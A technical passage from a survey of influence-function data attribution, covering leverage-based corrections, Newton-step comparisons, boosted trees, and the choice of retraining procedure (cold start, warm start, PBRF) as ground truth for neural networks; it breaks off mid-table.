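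They built most of the groups to make the approximation fail. Some groups contained examples with similar features or gradients, and others contained examples that all had a large positive or negative influence on the same query. They also used random groups for comparison. For each group, they measured how removing it changed a test prediction (except on MNIST), the test loss, and the total loss on the removed examples.

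The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, and the predicted effects were usually too small, except when removing the group lowered the test loss. Stronger penalties improved the correlation. Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. For groups of CDR examples labelled by the same rule, the rank correlation was 1. For groups of sentences written by the same crowdworker in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, it was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text.

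To explain these results, they compared the influence function with a single Newton step. For a removed group $T$, the Newton step predicts the parameters

$$\hat\theta_{\text{NS}}=\hat\theta+H_{-T}^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss and $H_{-T}$ is the Hessian of the summed objective without the group, both at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. The influence function uses the same formula with the Hessian of all the examples. On the four two-class datasets, the Newton step predicted the actual effects well, although less accurately on Diabetes. Most of the influence function's error therefore came from a Hessian that still included the removed examples. Their curvature makes the model look harder to move than it is after the removal, so the predicted change is too small.

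This error can change the ranking. If a group consists of $k$ identical copies of an example with leverage $h$, the Newton estimate of the change in a prediction equals the influence estimate divided by $1-kh$. Suppose two groups each have five copies, with a leverage of 0.15 per copy in the first and 0.02 in the second. If their influence estimates are 1 and 2, their Newton estimates are 4 and about 2.2, which reverses the order. Koh and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which the ranking fails for this reason. With groups of different examples, they could even give the two estimates opposite signs. They left open why the correlation was so high on real data.

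### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an answer based on leverage. Their rescaled influence function divides each example's estimated parameter change by $1-h_i$, which gives its Newton step, and adds up the results over a group:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{RIF}}=\hat\theta+\sum_{i\in T}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}.$$

If the examples have similar leverages, the correction multiplies every estimate by about the same number. The uncorrected influence function then ranks the examples correctly but underestimates the size of the effects, which is the pattern Koh and colleagues found. If the leverages differ greatly, the ranking can be wrong too.

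For squared loss, the influence function misses part of the effect of removing an example because the example has already pulled the trained model's prediction towards its own target. Yang and colleagues show that the influence function is equivalent to replacing the example's target with the model's prediction for it, which changes the target by the residual $r_i$. Actual removal, as shown earlier for kernel ridge regression, is equivalent to changing the target by $r_i/(1-h_i)$.

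When examples far outnumber parameters, most leverages are close to zero and the correction hardly matters. In the limit of a large dataset, the effect of removing an example then depends only on that example. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* explains that when the numbers of examples and parameters are comparable, each effect also depends on all the other training examples. A one-step formula that leaves the removed example out of the Hessian still works, because its error in the parameters shrinks roughly as $1/n$, while the change it predicts shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$.

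Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on logistic regressions for tasks that included classifying images, emails and sounds. The inputs were mostly features from pretrained networks. They removed groups of up to 5 percent of the training data and refitted each model with a very strict stopping rule. In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates were close to the true effects and to the full Newton step, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. Using fewer training examples or a weaker penalty made the ordinary influence function less accurate but affected the rescaled version much less.

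On a task with 9,600 images of cats and dogs and 2,048 features, the ordinary influence function did not even rank the groups correctly. Its error depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins chose the groups, so a group with a larger estimate could have a smaller true effect. The rescaled version remained accurate on this task but was less precise on the sound data, so rescaling does not remove all the error.

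Another leave-one-out test used mislabelled examples. A test image of a car or truck was added to the training set with the wrong label, then removed to measure the change in the model's logit for that same image. The ordinary influence function tended to underestimate this change, while the rescaled estimate was much closer. Someone using the ordinary influence function to find bad labels would therefore get scores that are too low for some of the mislabelled examples they most need to find.

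### Numerical results in high dimensions

In *Newfluence*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) compared a similar correction with exact leave-one-out effects on simulated data. They fitted penalized logistic regressions on up to 1,000 training examples, with twice as many parameters as examples. For each of 100 test points, they ranked the training examples by their effect on the loss and scored the ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

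| Penalty | Average leverage | $\tau$, influence function | $\tau$, Newfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average leverages follow from the effective number of parameters that Zou and colleagues report. With the weak penalty, a typical influence estimate is about a third of the true effect, but a $\tau$ of 0.88 means that 94 percent of the pairs are in the right order. The ranking stays mostly correct because the simulated inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution, which gives the examples similar leverages. Leverages can vary much more in real data with outliers or rare categories, so the ranking may be less accurate there.

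Newfluence differs from the ordinary influence function in two ways. It divides the parameter change by $1-h_i$ and computes the query's loss at the new parameters instead of multiplying the change by the loss gradient. The comparison therefore does not show how much each improvement contributes.

For generalized linear models such as logistic regression, the correction needs little extra computation, because each leverage takes one matrix-vector product once the inverse Hessian is available. A full Newton step needs a new inverse for every group, and its estimates for individual examples no longer add up to the estimate for the group. The correction is less convenient for large models, where storing the inverse is impractical. Koh and Liang's method solves one linear system per query, but computing all the leverages this way would mean solving one per training example.

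Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how these errors grow in logistic regression with $d$ Gaussian features. When one removes $k$ random examples, the Newton step's error in the parameters is of order

$$\frac{kd}{n^2},$$

and the difference between the Newton step and the influence function is of order

$$\frac{(k+d)\sqrt{kd}}{n^2},$$

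ignoring logarithmic factors. For a single removal, the second expression is larger than the first by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. With 100 features, the influence function's error should therefore be roughly ten times the Newton step's, apart from constants. The proof assumes that $k$ and $d$ are much smaller than $\sqrt n$, so it does not strictly cover a benchmark with 200 examples and 10 features.

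The same paper corrects a weakness of rescaled influence functions for large random groups. Each term in the sum accounts for removing its own example from the Hessian, but not for removing the others. Removing a random tenth of the data leaves only about 90 percent of the original curvature, so the parameters move further than the sum predicts. Multiplying the sum by $n/(n-k)$ corrects for this, though the factor is only 1.005 when removing one of 200 examples. In tests on 65,536 simulated examples and on film reviews, this doubly rescaled version and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two estimators, especially for large groups.

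### Boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees do not change smoothly when training data is removed. Brophy and colleagues tested eight methods for estimating influence on 22 tabular datasets, using four popular implementations of boosted trees. For each of 100 test examples per dataset, they removed between 0.1 and 2 percent of the training data, starting with the examples that each method ranked highest. They then retrained the model and measured the increase in the test example's loss.

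Groups chosen by exact leave-one-out effects did only slightly better than random groups. To find out why, Brophy and colleagues removed the examples one at a time. Removing the first example raised the loss more than removing any other method's first choice, as expected, because leave-one-out measures that effect directly. The loss then fell after the second removal, and further removals changed it little.

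The choice of splits explains how two large effects can cancel. Suppose a tree has three candidate splits, and the training algorithm uses the one with the highest score:

| Removed examples | Score of split A | Score of split B | Score of split C | Split used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 | 9.4 | A |
| Example 1 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.4 | B |
| Example 2 | 9 | 7.5 | 9.4 | C |
| Both | 8 | 7.5 | 7.4 | A |

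If splits B and C both give a poor prediction for the query, removing either example raises the query's loss sharply. Removing both brings back split A, so the loss hardly changes. Ranking examples by their exact individual effects therefore favours those whose removal happens to cause a switch to a worse split. Brophy and colleagues confirmed that a single removal changes the structure, finding clear changes in how often training examples landed in the same leaf as the query.

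Recomputing the ranking after every removal improved every method's results. Leave-one-out still fell behind LeafRefit and BoostIn, which adapts TracIn to boosted trees and also keeps the splits fixed. Brophy and colleagues conclude that fixed-split methods are better for choosing groups because they ignore the switches in splits and pick examples that resemble the query. This is good advice for finding influential groups, but a benchmark for single removals should still use the exact effects, and fixed-split estimators would score poorly on it.

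LeafInfluence and LeafRefit both keep the splits fixed, and differ only in that LeafInfluence applies the influence function, a linear approximation, to the leaf values. In the study, the two correlated highly with each other but poorly with full retraining, so most of their disagreement with the true effects comes from keeping the splits fixed.

### Isolating the errors in a convex model

On a convex benchmark, one can measure the error from each approximation by starting with the exact effect and introducing the approximations one at a time. This can be done by hand for a logistic regression with only an intercept, whose single parameter $\theta$ is the logit for every input. Fitted without a penalty to eight positive and two negative labels, the model predicts a positive label with probability 0.8, so $\theta=\ln 4\approx1.386$. Removing one negative label raises the probability to $8/9$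 and $\theta$ to $\ln 8\approx2.079$, an exact change of 0.693.

The removed label has a gradient of 0.8. The Hessian is $10\times0.8\times0.2=1.6$ with the label and 1.44 without it. The Newton step predicts a change of $0.8/1.44=0.556$, and the influence function predicts $0.8/1.6=0.5$. The next table shows the effect on the loss of two queries, one with a positive label and one with a negative label. Each row keeps all the approximations from the rows above it.

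| Approximation introduced | Effect on positive query | Effect on negative query |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact effect) | −0.105 | +0.588 |
| Multiply the parameter change by the query's gradient | −0.139 | +0.555 |
| Replace the refit with one Newton step | −0.111 | +0.444 |
| Keep the removed label in the Hessian | −0.100 | +0.400 |
| Add damping of 0.16 to the Hessian | −0.091 | +0.364 |
| Approximate the inverse with three terms of a series | −0.075 | +0.300 |

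The fourth row shows the ordinary influence function. For the positive query, its estimate is within about 5 percent of the exact effect, even though its parameter change is 28 percent too small. The linear approximation at the query exaggerates the fall in loss, which happens to offset the other errors. An estimate can therefore be accurate for the loss when its parameter change is not. For the negative query, all the errors go in the same direction, and the estimate is 32 percent too small.

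This example also shows that the Newton step can have a substantial error. It corrects less than a third of the influence function's error in $\theta$, because removing one of only two negative labels changes the curvature considerably. Removing a positive label is a milder change, for which the exact change in $\theta$ is −0.134, the Newton step gives −0.139, and the influence function gives −0.125.

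The same steps work on a larger benchmark:

- **Linearization at the query.** Multiply the exact parameter change by the query's gradient, and compare the result with the exact effect. In a linear model, there is no error if the measured quantity is the prediction or logit.
- **Change in curvature during the refit.** Replace the exact parameter change with one Newton step. For squared loss, this makes no difference.
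- **The removed example's share of the Hessian.** Compare the Newton step with the ordinary influence function. For a single removal from a generalized linear model, the two parameter changes differ by the factor $1-h_i$.
- **Damping.** Compare the results with and without damping. A penalized convex model already has an invertible Hessian, so it needs no damping.
- **Approximate inverse.** Solve the linear system directly with the same damping, then compare the result with LiSSA, EK-FAC or a random projection.

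Damping can change the estimates' ranking as well as their size. In a direction where the Hessian has curvature $s$, damping of $\delta$ multiplies the parameter change by $s/(s+\delta)$. With $\delta=0.1$, the change shrinks by 1 percent where the curvature is 10, but by half where it is 0.1. Examples that mainly affect the flatter directions therefore move down the ranking. The last row of the table shows the effect of stopping a series too early. The series converges only if the Hessian is scaled down enough, and heavier scaling requires more terms. The example divides the Hessian by 4, and three terms give only 82 percent of the inverse.

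The size of each error depends on the order of the approximations. Koh and colleagues, for example, calculate the measured quantity at the Newton step's parameters before they linearize it. A comparison should use the same order for every estimator.

The hinge loss needs one more check because it consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, and its second derivative does not show how close a training example is to that kink. Koh and Liang smoothed this loss for their support vector machine only in the influence calculation, keeping the trained weights and the true effects the same, which isolated the error due to the kink. Increasing the smoothing parameter from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced the correlation with the true effects only slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91.

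## Which retraining procedure counts as the truth for a neural network

Removing a training example from a penalized logistic regression has one correct result, but with a neural network the result depends on the retraining procedure, even if every random choice stays the same. One can start again from the initial parameters or continue from the trained ones, and train for more or fewer steps. Influence estimates can agree closely with the results of one procedure and be unrelated to those of another. Researchers have therefore disagreed about whether influence functions fail on neural networks or whether the tests compared their estimates with the wrong quantity.

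### How the starting point changes the effect

Suppose a linear model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, and its two training examples are the input (1,0) with target 1 and the input (1,1) with target 3. Only the parameters (1,2) fit both examples exactly. Without the second example, any parameters with $\theta_1=1$ fit exactly, and gradient descent never changes $\theta_2$ because the remaining input has $x_2=0$.

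Retraining from (0,0) therefore ends at (1,0), and retraining from (0,5) ends at (1,5). Continuing from the trained parameters leaves them unchanged, because the remaining example already has zero loss. For a query with input (0,1), removing the example changes the prediction by −2, +3 or 0, respectively, and all three are valid results.

Networks with more parameters than training examples have the same problem. Two procedures are common:

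- **Cold-start retraining** trains again from the initial parameters without the removed example. It produces the model that would have existed if the example had never been in the training set.
- **Warm-start retraining** continues from the already trained parameters without the removed example. It shows how the existing model would change.

The influence function uses derivatives at the trained parameters, so it is more like retraining from a warm start than from a cold start. In the two-example model, every residual is zero, so the influence estimate is also zero, which matches the warm-start result but neither of the cold-start results.

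### How extra training changes the effect

Even a model with a single minimum can give several answers if training stops early. The earlier constant model has the targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose mean is 4, or 2.5 without the 10. If each step closes a tenth of the distance to the mean of the targets in use, ten steps from zero with all five targets bring the prediction only to 2.61.

| Run without the target 10 | Run it is compared with | Measured effect |
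|---|---|---|
| Cold start, 10 steps | Original 10 steps | −0.98 |
| Cold start, 15 steps | Original 10 steps | −0.62 |
| Cold start, 15 steps | 15 steps on all the data | −1.19 |
| Warm start, 5 more steps | Original 10 steps | −0.04 |
| Warm start, 5 more steps | 5 more steps on all the data | −0.61 |
| Either start, to convergence | Full-data model at convergence | −1.50 |

The effect in the fourth row is nearly zero because five more steps on all the data would have raised the prediction by 0.57, which almost cancels the effect of the removal. The same error can also produce a false effect. Removing the target 4 leaves the mean unchanged, so it has no effect at convergence, but the warm start without a comparison run gives +0.57.

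The remedy is a control run, which gives the model the same extra training on all the data. Subtracting the control's result corrects the size and sign of each effect. For a single query, this subtracts the same number from every deletion's effect, so the correlation does not change. Each query has its own control value, so a correlation that pools several queries can change.

Counting training in epochs, or passes over the data, can introduce a similar error because deleting an example can change the number of steps. With 1,025 examples in batches of 8, an epoch has 129 steps, but after one deletion it has 128. Suppose a model that predicts a single constant is still 0.1 away from the mean of its 1,025 targets, and each step closes a tenth of the distance. The missing step would have moved the prediction by 0.01, whereas deleting a target with a residual of 2 moves the mean by only about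 0.002. If the code discards incomplete batches, deleting one of 1,024 examples also leaves seven others unused in each epoch. If the learning rate decays over the whole run, changing the number of steps may also change the rate at every step.

Fixing the number of steps, the learning-rate schedule and the batches avoids these problems. The retraining run then drops the removed example from its batch and leaves the other batches unchanged, as in Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small. If the shortened batch originally had 8 examples, the experimenter must still choose whether to divide its loss by 7 or 8. Dividing by 7 gives the other examples more weight in that step. Without a penalty, the divisor doesn't affect the result at convergence, but it does if training stops earlier. In the first row of the table, dividing by 5 throughout changes the effect from −0.98 to −1.19.

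### An early success with a small network

In 2017, Koh and Liang used a warm start to test influence functions on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which they had trained for 500,000 steps on a tenth of MNIST. They removed each of the 100 most influential images for a misclassified query in turn, each time training for 30,000 more steps. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86.

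Training had not converged. Another 500,000 steps, each using all the training images, reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so damping of 0.01 was added to it.

Their appendix helps to explain why the correlation was still high. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average loss that remains when training stops. After removing example $i$, a single Newton step from the trained parameters changes them by approximately

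$$-H^{-1}g+\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta).$$

The first term is the effect of further training and is the same for every removed example. The second is the influence estimate. To a first approximation, unfinished training therefore adds the same constant to every example's effect on a given query, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The argument requires the trained parameters to be close to a minimum, and it describes one Newton step rather than 30,000 steps of the Adam optimizer.

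The experiment is good evidence that influence functions can predict the results of warm-start retraining in a small network. It did not test cold-start retraining, and it used only images with large estimated effects, for which agreement is usually better.

### The evidence for fragility

Basu and colleagues questioned how far this success extends. They began with Iris, where they could rule out solver error by using the exact Hessian. They trained a network with one hidden layer of five units for 60,000 full-batch steps, then removed one training example and continued for 7,500 steps. For the query with the highest loss, the Spearman correlation over the most influential sixth of the training data was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the parameters) and 0.508 without it.

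The Hessian was singular in the network without weight decay, so the estimate needed damping of 0.001. The estimated parameter changes also differed much more from the actual ones than in the network with weight decay. This fits the two-example model above, which has many solutions when there is no penalty, and the starting point determines which one training reaches. In the Iris test, though, every retraining run started from the trained parameters, so differences between cold and warm starts cannot explain the drop to 0.508.

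The influence estimates were also less accurate for larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units reduced the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers reduced it too. Stronger weight decay could partly reverse the drop. In one deep network, raising it from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues removed the 40 most influential images one at a time and continued training for 6 percent of the original steps. The table gives the Pearson correlations for the query with the highest loss. VGG and ResNet are families of deep image classifiers, and the number in each model's name is its number of layers.

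| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.41 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The small networks clearly did best on MNIST. The evidence for weight decay is weaker, because three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. Each number comes from one query and 40 deletions, so small differences mean little.

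Basu and colleagues' test on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, shows how unreliable the ground truth itself can be. For two queries, they removed each of the 50 most influential images in turn and trained a ResNet-50 for two more epochs. The correlations between the estimated and measured effects were below 0.15. Training for two more epochs on all the data also changed the loss, lowering it by 0.679 for one query and raising it by 0.066 for the other. They concluded that changes from the extra training alone can outweigh the effect of removing an image.

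That result makes the low correlations hard to interpret. If further training only added a constant to the measured effects, it would not change the correlation for each query. But deleting an image may change the outcome of two epochs of small-batch training in ways that have little to do with that image. The measured effects would then be mostly noise, and a low correlation with them would not show that the estimates are wrong.

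Basu and colleagues defended the warm start by comparing it with retraining from scratch. The two procedures gave similar parameters and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Later results suggest that this agreement may not hold for other networks.

### A repetition of the Iris test

In 2023, Epifano and colleagues repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with five units per layer. Neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the Spearman correlation in an analysis of variance. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing, but agreed with Basu and colleagues that weight decay helps.

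Repeating the experiment was an improvement, because differences between random seeds can look like effects of network size. But Epifano and colleagues also changed the test by retraining only the network's top layer and computing influence only for that layer's parameters. With the lower layers fixed, this amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, a convex problem on which influence functions should do well whatever the network's size.

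The depth experiment also provides little evidence about whether depth harms influence estimates when the whole network is retrained. With five units per layer and three classes, the top layer has 18 parameters (15 weights and 3 biases) at every depth, so adding layers changes the features but not the number of parameters in the influence calculation.

Epifano and colleagues also chose the 40 training examples with the highest loss, whereas the original test used those with the highest influence. Failing to find a significant effect does not show that the effect is zero, especially when the results vary a lot between runs.

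Their own results on larger networks support part of the original claim. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew, and only a small fully connected network on MNIST had a significant correlation. They suspected that the warm start caused the weak correlations. On Iris the query's loss settled smoothly during retraining, but on MNIST it jumped, which they took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. If so, the retrained model differs from the original for reasons other than the removed example.

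The Iris results therefore do not settle whether network size affects agreement, though both groups found that agreement was poor in larger networks. Neither experiment showed which part of the retraining procedure or the estimate caused the poor agreement.

### Five sources of mismatch

Bae and colleagues examined this in 2022 with the series of intermediate runs described earlier. The difference between neighbouring runs measures how much a single change matters.

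| Run | Change from the run above | Name of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | | |
| Warm start | Starts from the trained parameters | Warm-start gap |
| Proximal warm start | Adds a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | Proximity gap |
| PBRF | Replaces the training loss with a penalty for changing the trained model's predictions | Non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | Treats the network's outputs as linear and the loss as quadratic | Linearization error |
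| Influence estimate | Solves the resulting equations approximately | Solver error |

Damping the Hessian by adding $\lambda$ to its diagonal has the same effect as adding a proximity penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$, to the objective, where $\theta^s$ denotes the trained parameters. The non-convergence gap arises because the influence function accounts only for the removal of the example, while actual retraining also continues to fit the other examples.

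Bae and colleagues trained each base model for $K$ epochs and deleted 20 random examples, one at a time. The warm-start runs and the later runs lasted $K/2$ epochs. The cold-start runs lasted $1.5K$ epochs, to match the warm-start total including the base model's training, and used the original batch order for the first $K$ epochs. They measured each gap as the average distance between the two models' outputs on the training data.

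| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

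Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, and the transformer is a small language model. In all three neural networks, the warm-start and non-convergence gaps were much larger than the linearization and solver errors, so most of the mismatch came from comparing the estimate with a different training procedure.

These distances measure how far the models moved, but not how much each gap lowers a correlation. Even a very large gap can leave the ranking of the deletions intact if it moves every retrained model in the same way, so the correlations with measured effects are also needed.

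### The proximal Bregman response function

The PBRF is the result of the fourth run in the sequence. Let $u_j(\theta)$ be the network's output for training example $j$, let $u_j^s$ be its output at the trained parameters, and let $\ell_j(u)$ be the loss for output $u$. The parameters after removing example $i$ are

$$\theta_{-i}^{\text{PBRF}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\big(u_j(\theta),u_j^s\big)-\frac1n\,\ell_i\big(u_i(\theta)\big)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2.$$

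The first term uses the Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new output is from the old one:

$$D_j(u,u_j^s)=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(u_j^s)-\nabla\ell_j(u_j^s)^\top(u-u_j^s).$$

For the squared loss $\tfrac12(y-u)^2$, this is $\tfrac12(u-u_j^s)^2$, which doesn't depend on the true target $y$. The first term therefore trains the network to reproduce its own predictions. The second term subtracts the removed example's loss, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. Without the second term, the trained parameters would already be the best solution, even if training stopped early, so any change is a response to the removed example.

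For a linear model trained to its minimum, the gradient terms in the divergences sum to zero. Without damping, the objective then equals the average loss without example $i$, up to a constant, so the PBRF gives the ordinary leave-one-out effect. The PBRF and the leave-one-out effect differ when training is unfinished, there are several minima, or there is damping.

Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates of the change in test loss with three versions of the truth on a tenth of MNIST. These are the Pearson correlations:

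| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

For the multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers (here with two hidden layers of 1,024 units), the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with cold-start retraining. A few extreme values probably produced this negative result, since the Spearman correlation was 0.01. The paper's appendix also gives a Pearson correlation of −0.10 for what appears to be the same comparison. With only 20 deletions, the safe conclusion is that the test found no useful agreement with cold-start retraining, not that the estimates reliably point the wrong way. The agreement with the PBRF is far too strong to be due to chance.

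Some of the disagreement with warm-start retraining came from the lack of a control. Bae and colleagues also continued training with and without the removed example, then added the difference in parameters to the original model. This raised the Pearson correlation with influence estimates from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy. Subtracting the control's parameters can change the correlation within a query because it moves the model back near its original trained parameters before the loss is measured, whereas subtracting the control's loss on that query would leave the correlation unchanged.

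### Whether the PBRF should replace retraining

The strongest reason to use the PBRF is that it separates numerical error from other sources of error. A researcher who develops a faster way to approximate the inverse Hessian needs to know how closely it matches the intended calculation. Comparing its estimates with retraining cannot show this, because even a perfect solver could score near zero. The PBRF also works with models trained in the ordinary way.

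But the PBRF shares the influence function's assumptions. It starts from the same trained parameters, uses the same damping and ignores the effect of further training on the other examples. Estimators designed to follow the training process, such as unrolled differentiation, could predict the results of retraining better and still score worse against the PBRF.

The damping gives an especially clear illustration. As $\lambda$ grows, the PBRF and the influence estimate both approach a parameter change of

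$$\frac{1}{n\lambda}\nabla L(z_i,\theta^s).$$

Raising the damping $\lambda$ can bring the correlation between influence estimates and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) close to 1 while moving both further from the results of ordinary retraining. A score against the PBRF is therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\lambda$, and two estimators with different damping are scored against different targets.

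The PBRF also doesn't measure the effect of training without the example. In the constant model that stopped at 2.61, the PBRF without damping gives an effect of −1.85 for removing the target 10. The influence estimate is −1.48, a fifth smaller, because that target has a leverage of 0.2. Repeating the ten steps without the target gives −0.98, or −1.19 with the divisor kept at 5, and training to convergence gives −1.50. The PBRF effect is larger in magnitude than all three retraining effects because the target's residual is still large when training stops.

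Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions do not depend on exact retraining. They gave random labels to a tenth of the training examples in a small version of MNIST, then ranked the examples by how much removing each one changes its own loss under the PBRF. The first 20 percent of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels. Influence functions gave similar results. Bae and colleagues also argue that the effect of longer training is a nuisance when trying to understand a particular example.

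This is a good defence of influence functions as a tool for finding suspicious data. It does not help someone deciding whether to leave data out of the next training run, who needs to know what training without the data would produce. A high correlation with the PBRF is evidence that an influence function has been computed accurately, but a claim about retraining needs separate evidence.

### Why the prediction fades over time

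Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023), identify five assumptions that could explain the poor results on retraining:

1. The loss is convex.
2. The Hessian is invertible and numerically stable.
3. Influence functions based on the Hessian can ignore the path that training takes.
4. TracIn can add up the contributions of separate steps, as if a change at one step did not affect the later ones.
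5. A small change in an example's weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters.

They find ways around the first four. Even if the loss is not convex, when the Hessian is invertible, a small change in the weights moves a stationary point of the loss to a nearby one, and the influence function gives the direction of that move. If the Hessian is singular, one can restrict the calculation to directions with nonzero curvature. For the training path, they derive the missing term that carries earlier changes forward, and the same term appears in the recursion for unrolled differentiation. None of this guarantees that retraining will reach the nearby stationary point.

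The fifth assumption causes more trouble. Let $S$ be the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, and let $\epsilon$ be the size of the change in the loss. Their bound on the distance between the original and changed parameters is

$$C\epsilon S\,\big(1+e^{2AS}\big),$$

where $C$ and $A$ are constants that depend on the loss. The bound allows two training runs to separate exponentially, even if they use the same batches in the same order. Such bounds are often pessimistic, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance directly in BERT, a language model that they trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They gave 16 training examples extra weight, and the distance did grow exponentially. For BERT, the fitted growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At the learning rate of $10^{-5}$ used to train the model,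 10,000 steps add up to 0.1, so even the lowest rate would multiply the distance by about 20.

They then tested how long influence scores remain useful. Starting from a saved model, they reduced the weight of one training example and compared the losses at every step with those of a control run. They did this for 32 training examples and 16 queries, and repeated the test 25 times for BERT and 9 times for the ResNet. For BERT, the correlation between scores and changes in loss was high after a few steps but soon fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and fell more slowly. The correlation also faded in two other networks.

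The intervention subtracted a hundredth of the example's loss from the loss of every batch, rather than removing the example. If the batch loss is an average, this is 500 times the example's normal weight in a training set of 50,000 images. Removing the example is a smaller change, so its effect might follow the linear prediction for longer. Even so, the fading is strong evidence against judging an influence score by a single retraining run of arbitrary length.

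Researchers can also mistake a solver's failure for a failure of the influence function. In these experiments, influence estimates computed with conjugate gradients had no predictive power at any step, because that method assumes the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Conjugate residuals, a related method without this assumption, gave useful estimates.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that it is incorrect to evaluate influence functions against retraining from scratch, and recommend reporting accuracy over a limited number of additional training steps. Their results justify that recommendation, but whether retraining from scratch is the wrong test depends on how the scores will be used. If a user relies on them to predict the results of retraining from scratch, they should be tested against it, and a low correlation is a useful result.

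### Further training when only the final model is available

People often want to study a model that someone else trained. They may have the model and its training data but not the initial parameters, saved checkpoints or training code, so they can't do cold-start retraining. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training as the standard for this case.

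Their procedure continues training from the final parameters twice, once on all the data and once without example $i$. Call the resulting parameters $\theta^{+}$ and $\theta_{-i}^{+}$. The score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_q,\theta_{-i}^{+})-f(z_q,\theta^{+})\big],$$

where the expectation is over random elements of the further training, such as the order of the examples, and both runs in a pair share the same random choices. This is warm-start retraining with a control run and averaging. It measures how sensitive the final model is to an example, whereas cold-start retraining measures what the example contributed during training.

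The two can be very different. In the two-example model at the start of the section, further training without the second example changes nothing, even though that example determined the value of $\theta_2$. Likewise, a network may keep most of what it learned from an example when training continues without it. A small score therefore does not show that the example had little effect on the original training.

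The amount of further training also affects which estimator looks best. Near a minimum, suppose the loss is quadratic, and let $c_i$ be the part of the removed example's gradient that lies along a direction with curvature $h$. After $T$ full-batch steps with learning rate $\eta$, the removal has changed the parameters in that direction by approximately

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}\,\frac{c_i}{n}.$$

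After one step, this is $\eta c_i/n$, so the gradient dot product ranks the examples correctly. As $T$ grows, it approaches $c_i/(hn)$, which is the influence function. The speed of approach depends on the curvature of the direction. With $\eta=0.1$, a direction with curvature 1 is within 1 percent of the limit after 50 steps, while a direction with curvature 0.01 has covered only 5 percent of the distance.

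Wei and colleagues saw part of this pattern on tabular, image and text data. Estimators that use only gradients sometimes agreed well with further training at first, but got worse as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never agreed as well as the gradient methods did at their best. The quadratic formula does not explain this gap. The loss may not be close enough to quadratic, or the approximations to the Hessian may be too crude. On a small network, inverting the damped Hessian directly could distinguish these explanations.

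### Choosing the standard

The choice of standard should follow from the decision that the estimates will support, and researchers should make it before they see any scores.

| Question | Standard | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| What model would training have produced without this example? | Cold-start retraining | Initial parameters, number of steps, schedule and remaining batches |
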